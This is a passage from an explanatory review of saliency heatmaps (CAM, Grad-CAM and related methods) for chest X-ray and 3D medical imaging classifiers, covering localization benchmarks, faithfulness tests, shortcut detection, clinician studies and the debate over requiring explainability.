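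Grad-CAM had significantly better overlap than the radiologists on atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). On consolidation, its overlap was more than twice theirs. But these findings have vague borders, and the radiologists often disagreed about how to outline them. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding, so the overlap results are weak evidence that it locates either condition better than they do.

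The comparison was fairly generous to Grad-CAM. Saporta and colleagues averaged heatmaps from several trained versions of the network, and a single version had lower overlap on all ten findings. The overlap score also left out cases where the model produced no region. A poor score could still arise because the network relies on the wrong part of the X-ray or because the heatmap misrepresents what the network relies on, and they could not tell which.

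### Position controls

Hearts and effusions appear in much the same place on most frontal X-rays, so a box placed without looking at the image can score well. Choe and colleagues had used a centred blob to test for this in photographs, and Qiu applied the idea to chest X-rays.

Qiu trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and drew a box around the largest region of each heatmap with values above half of the heatmap's range. For each box, he made three controls for position, all the same size as the original: one shifted, one placed at random and one in the centre of the image. He compared the heatmap with whichever control did best for that finding. The IoU needed to pass was 0.1, compared with the usual 0.5 for photographs. The table gives results for DenseNet-121.

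| | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that pass, average over eight findings | 48.4% | 53.3% |
| Best position controls | 37.1% | 36.3% |
| Findings on which the heatmap beats its control | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| The same, scored by the share of the predicted box inside the true box | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

A misplaced copy of CAM's box thus scores about three quarters as high as CAM does. The counts cover the seven findings that are informative, meaning that a fixed box does not automatically pass. They leave out enlarged heart because a fixed box passes every time when only a tenth of it has to fall inside the true box.

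The counts are conservative, since a heatmap had to clearly outperform the control in all three training runs. Grad-CAM located only 13% of nodules under the more lenient measure, but in every run it passed on several boxes where the control failed, and the control never passed where Grad-CAM failed. An average can therefore mislead, because Grad-CAM's low score on nodules reflects real information about position, which a perfect score on enlarged heart might not.

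Qiu repeated the test on CheXlocalize, where CAM beat its controls on two or three of eight findings. Grad-CAM beat its controls on two of eight or three of ten, depending on the measure. Under the lenient measure, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8%, slightly below its controls' 60.6%.

The results for the CheXlocalize radiologists show that the test can be passed. Qiu treated the three radiologists' outlines as predictions and compared them with position controls too. They beat the controls on four to seven of seven or eight findings. The best result, seven of eight, fell to four of eight when he swapped the two groups and scored the reference outlines against the three radiologists' outlines. The three radiologists had drawn smaller regions, typically 68% of the reference area, and a small box's control is easy to beat because it rarely overlaps anything by chance. The radiologists still did better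 than the heatmaps, but in the least favourable comparison they led CAM by only one finding (four of eight against three).

### How threshold and box size move the score

Grad-CAM's lead over CAM in these tests is odd. On networks like Qiu's, which have the layers CAM requires, the two maps differ only in that Grad-CAM removes negative values. The difference probably comes from the threshold. If a map runs from −2 to 4, half of its range is at 1. Once the negative values become 0, half of the range is at 2, so fewer cells pass and the box shrinks. Qiu's measurements fit this account:

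| Map | Threshold | Median box area, relative to the true box | IoU of at least 0.1 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 50% | 5.92 times | 52.7% | 14.1% |
| CAM | 70% | 2.09 times | 58.8% | 7.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 50% | 2.80 times | 56.9% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 60% | 1.78 times | 58.1% | 7.3% |

The two methods score nearly the same when each uses a suitable threshold. Raising CAM's threshold from 50% to 70% adds 6 points on the lenient measure but halves the score on the strict one, although the heatmap is unchanged. A box 5.92 times the size of the true one can reach an IoU of at most 0.17, so CAM's successes on the strict measure come from cases where its box was much closer to the right size.

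Box size can even change which method scores higher. Qiu also proposes PACE, which multiplies the class activation map by a second map showing how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. PACE beat its position controls on five or six of the seven informative findings in ChestX-ray14. On CheXlocalize, it scored 5.6 points below CAM at the usual threshold but 1.3 points above it when their boxes were similar in size, a difference too small to be significant. When Qiu drew the box around the region with the highest peak instead of the largest region, PACE lost 21.6 points on ChestX-ray14, while CAM lost less than 1 point.

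The study has limits that affect more than PACE. ChestX-ray14 has only 79 to 180 boxes per finding, so sampling error alone is 2 to 5 points, and each box comes from a single radiologist. All the boxes are in the official test set, which leaves none for choosing a threshold. Qiu selected PACE's settings on the same boxes he used to score it. CAM and Grad-CAM were already standard methods, so the position controls are better evidence about them than about PACE.

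### Three-dimensional scans

On CT and MRI, a heatmap also has to mark the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) asked a radiologist to judge 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional network, 50 each for breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. The radiologist did not know which method had produced each map. Only 37 of the 150 maps marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked the lesion's core.

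The team's own model examines each slice separately and then uses a transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input. Maps of those weights marked the right slice in 136 of 150 cases and the core of the lesion in 57. However, the comparison changes the classifier as well as the heatmap, so some of Grad-CAM's failures may be due to its classifier. On knee scans, where no Grad-CAM map found the right slice, that classifier had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.85 for the transformer. The result also depends on the judgment of one radiologist with five years of experience.

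### Building location into the classifier

CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells of the last feature maps, but each cell also depends on pixels outside the area it covers, because convolutional layers mix neighbouring positions. Evidence in one part of an X-ray can therefore raise the value of a cell some distance away.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) prevents this mixing between regions. The model cuts a 512-pixel X-ray into 64 square patches and runs the same network on each patch separately. It then averages the 64 scores for each finding and converts the average into a probability. A patch can affect the result only through its own score, so the grid of scores serves as the heatmap and shows evidence both for and against a finding.

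The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, MedicalPatchNet had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network applied to whole images. Across all 14 CheXpert labels, the figures were 0.902 and 0.911. Performance dropped most for pneumonia, and larger patches helped there, which suggests that the network needs more context to recognize it.

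MedicalPatchNet's average hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the whole-image network and 0.814 for radiologists. However, its patch scores beat Grad-CAM on only four of ten findings, with the largest leads on pneumothorax, support devices and lung lesions. The test set has few cases of pneumothorax or lung lesions, so those two results are uncertain. A second version, which multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability, is more convincing because it beat Grad-CAM on nine of ten findings, although its average was slightly lower at 0.471.

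MedicalPatchNet's patch design improved on Grad-CAM for one type of network, but it has not beaten the best Grad-CAM result. Saporta and colleagues' hit-rate gap of 29.4% implies an average hit rate of about 0.57 for Grad-CAM on their combined DenseNet-121 models, higher than either version of MedicalPatchNet on the same test set.

The overlap scores depend on which cases are included. When Wienholt and colleagues included false alarms and missed findings, MedicalPatchNet's best average IoU was 0.069 and Grad-CAM's was 0.052. On correctly detected findings alone, Grad-CAM scored higher, with 0.227 to MedicalPatchNet's 0.168.

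Wienholt and colleagues also show an X-ray on which the models wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax. The heatmaps from MedicalPatchNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM all highlighted a chest tube, revealing the probable cause of the error. The hit rate excludes this case, however, because an X-ray without a pneumothorax has no true region to hit.

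## What a heatmap tells a clinician about a model's errors

A score such as "pneumonia, 90%" gives a doctor nothing to check against the X-ray. A heatmap can direct the doctor to the suspected region, and it may also reveal that the model relied on the wrong cue. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a brain scan that a model correctly classified as showing a tumor, even though the heatmap (made with ReX, a method unrelated to CAM) marked the eyeball. Such mistakes are common enough that developers remove eyes and skulls from brain scans before training.

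Researchers also present heatmaps as evidence that a model works as it should. The October 2026 paper on *FLIFuse*, a network that distinguishes viral from bacterial pneumonia, includes Grad-CAM maps whose hot spots largely match the visible disease, and cites this match to show that the network is interpretable. But a few such maps are weak evidence that a model works properly unless its maps look different when it is wrong.

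### Finding shortcuts across many X-rays

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used class activation maps to look for shortcuts in X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network could score well by recognizing the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

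The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from both hospitals. They then made heatmaps from this network for 100 NIH X-rays. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in a heatmap were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and the corners of the image contributed especially strongly. Heatmaps of single X-rays highlighted a metal marker that technicians place on the patient.

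These maps are for the network that identifies hospitals, so they cannot show that a pneumonia network used the same cues. A second experiment tested a pneumonia network directly. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates in the training data, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When 99% of the pneumonia cases in training came from Mount Sinai, its AUROC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia, which did not help it with X-rays from Indiana.

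Another network perfectly separated X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards. The team had to review the images manually to discover that the emergency department's scanners stored them with inverted colors and distinctive text.

Developers can average a hundred heatmaps, form a suspicion and test it by retraining the network, but a doctor has only one map for one patient. A hot spot on a metal marker is a useful warning, but one on the lung is much less informative because correct and incorrect predictions can depend on the same regions. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) warns of this overlap and recommends comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions across many cases.

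### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A heatmap is plausible if it marks what a doctor would recognize as the disease, and faithful if it marks the regions that drive the model's output. If a model detects a pneumothorax by its chest tube, a faithful heatmap marks the tube, while a plausible one marks the collapsed lung. The hit rate and IoU measure only how well a heatmap agrees with a human's marks.

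Deletion tests measure a heatmap's faithfulness by hiding parts of the image, hottest first, and recording how quickly the model's confidence drops. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran such tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They summarized each test by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they removed patches from the network's calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, compared with 0.512 for removing patches in random order. When they painted the patches black instead, the scores were 0.347 and 0.355. Black patches probably make the scan so unlike the training images that confidence drops sharply whichever patches they cover.

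Grad-CAM tied for the best deletion score even though its map of a malignant lesion was more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods. A reader judging the maps by appearance might well have preferred a less faithful method. But the classifier was right on only 57% of scans, and the ranking may differ for stronger models.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map still outlines the bird in a photo, the outline cannot reflect what the trained network learned. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed.

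Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop traces positive influences back to individual pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the randomization test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it marks the right regions. Whether a method passes also depends on how much the map is required to change. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues required a map to change as much as if it came from a different image. Guided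 Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed by that standard.

Arun and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. They scored localization by the area under the precision-recall curve. As a baseline, they averaged the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images and used the result for every X-ray.

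| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |

Every method failed at least one of the team's criteria. XRAI located disease best but failed the randomization test on both datasets. Grad-CAM passed that test but located pneumothorax no better than the average outline did, and pneumonia worse than the average box did.

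Two other criteria required separately trained networks to produce similar maps. These criteria are less convincing, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ.

Arun and colleagues recommend detection or segmentation networks for locating disease. These networks learn from marked regions and predict a box or outline directly, but these outputs do not explain how a separate classifier reached its score.

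### Attention maps of vision-language models

Newer medical systems answer written questions about an image. Their heatmaps often show attention, the weight the model gives each part of the image while producing its answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these maps mark the evidence behind the answer, using LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL and three versions of Google's MedGemma.

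On 637 X-rays with radiologists' boxes, the original MedGemma placed 3.7% of its attention inside the true box, less than the 4.2% to 5.2% it placed in control boxes elsewhere. Covering each patch of the X-ray in turn showed how much the answer depended on that patch. Attention correlated slightly negatively with this measure of importance for all three MedGemma versions and Qwen3-VL (−0.05 to −0.17). LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a map had little visual evidence to mark.

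Two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM served as a comparison. Their heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. One of the classifiers, a DenseNet-121, also passed an insertion test, which restores an image gradually, starting with the areas the heatmap marks as hottest. It scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 when the areas were restored in random order.

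The results don't fully support Sadanandan and Behzadan's conclusion that the classifiers pass where the vision-language models fail. One type of MedGemma map reached hit rates of 44% to 51% on the radiologists' outlines, above the DenseNet's 37.5%. The attention maps failed most clearly on the patch-covering test, but the paper reports no such result for the classifiers. The study is therefore good evidence against trusting these attention maps, but only modest evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful.

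### Detecting errors at a new hospital

Even a faithful map may not help a doctor recognize a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then applied them to 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 predictions, counting each finding on each X-ray as one. Between 47% and 66% of the positive predictions were false, depending on the model and site.

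On findings that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. The team mainly wanted to know whether the maps could separate correct calls from false ones. To measure how strongly a map concentrates on the chest, they divided the share of its heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. For example, if the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5.

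The DenseNet's median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and false calls. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct calls from false ones. Confidence here means the distance between a score and the threshold for a positive call.

| DenseNet-121, positive calls | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Heatmap concentration alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
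| Change from adding concentration to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

When the team calibrated the detector on NIH data, the results ruled out a gain from the heatmap of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. In Hanoi, the heatmap made the DenseNet's detector worse because more concentrated maps were more often right there. The detector had learned the opposite from the NIH data, where such maps were slightly more often wrong.

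Much of the reversal probably comes from differences between the hospitals in their mix of findings and errors. Within single findings, concentration was close to chance at both sites, with median AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53. Noisy NIH labels may also have caused some true findings to be counted as false calls. Refitting the detector with local labels did not significantly improve the detection of false calls at any site, but outside the NIH it improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons.

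In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive predictions were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting predictions by heatmap concentration raised the false share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

A class activation map only divides the class score among regions of the image, so a confident false positive can look plausible. If a network mistakes a nipple shadow for a lung nodule, the heatmap marks the shadow, which is where a nodule could easily be. The map looks plausible to a doctor and correctly shows what produced the network's score, even though the diagnosis is wrong. Both of the study's models passed a randomization test, so their maps did depend on what the models had learned.

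Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, however. A map centered on a chest tube can score as well as one centered on the disease, although a radiologist would notice the difference. No clinicians took part, so the study cannot show how well they would use the maps to spot errors.

### Experiments with clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues examined this question in a randomized study published in JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw only the model's predictions, and the rest also saw heatmaps on the chest X-ray.

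Each clinician worked through nine written cases with X-rays and test results. The first two had no AI input, and clinicians' baseline accuracy on them was 73%, according to the medical magazine The Hospitalist. Six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that three of each clinician's cases used deliberately biased models. One of these models gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

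| Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In a study by Jabbour's team, heatmaps raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when the model was sound. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of them, which was not a significant improvement. This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, because the team had made the errors obvious by using maps that focused entirely on irrelevant areas, and real maps of false calls usually look more plausible.

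The study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average. Their work involved making treatment decisions, and they did not specialize in reading X-rays, so radiologists might have noticed more.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Maps that mark important regions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In one of the more favorable results, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and a heatmap, so most of the gain came from the predictions. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of an image, so the result is weak evidence about CAM.

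Arun and colleagues cite a study on diabetic eye disease in which heatmaps brought no improvement over the model's prediction alone. They also cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backprop highly. But Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, so clinicians' approval is poor evidence that a heatmap is faithful to the model.

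### Should medical AI have to be explainable?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations cannot provide assurance about decisions for individual patients. They call instead for rigorous validation, both at the hospital that supplied the training data and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability. Babic and colleagues made a related objection in *Science* that year. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an after-the-fact explanation has made a model understandable.

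This objection applies especially to heatmaps because they mark a region without identifying which feature in it affected the model's output. A hot spot at the base of a lung could reflect fluid, a wire or the texture of the scan. The doctor has to infer which, and will probably assume it was a medical feature such as fluid.

Chapagai and colleagues note that FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in the BMJ in 2025, lists explainability among six principles for trustworthy medical AI. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, gives a common reason for wanting explainability, that clinicians may distrust and avoid systems they cannot understand. Heatmaps may well increase trust, but that helps patients only if clinicians trust correct predictions more than wrong ones. In Jabbour's study, biased models misled clinicians almost as much with heatmaps as without them.

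Explainability also covers more than heatmaps. In several studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. A developer could therefore accept the guideline's principle and still agree with Ghassemi and colleagues about heatmaps.

A model has to be validated on cases from the hospital where it will be used. When Chapagai's team moved the DenseNet from the NIH to Stanford, it still ranked X-rays for lung edema well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But with the threshold set at the NIH, the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The team recommends using labeled cases from each new hospital to reset the thresholds before anyone relies on the model.
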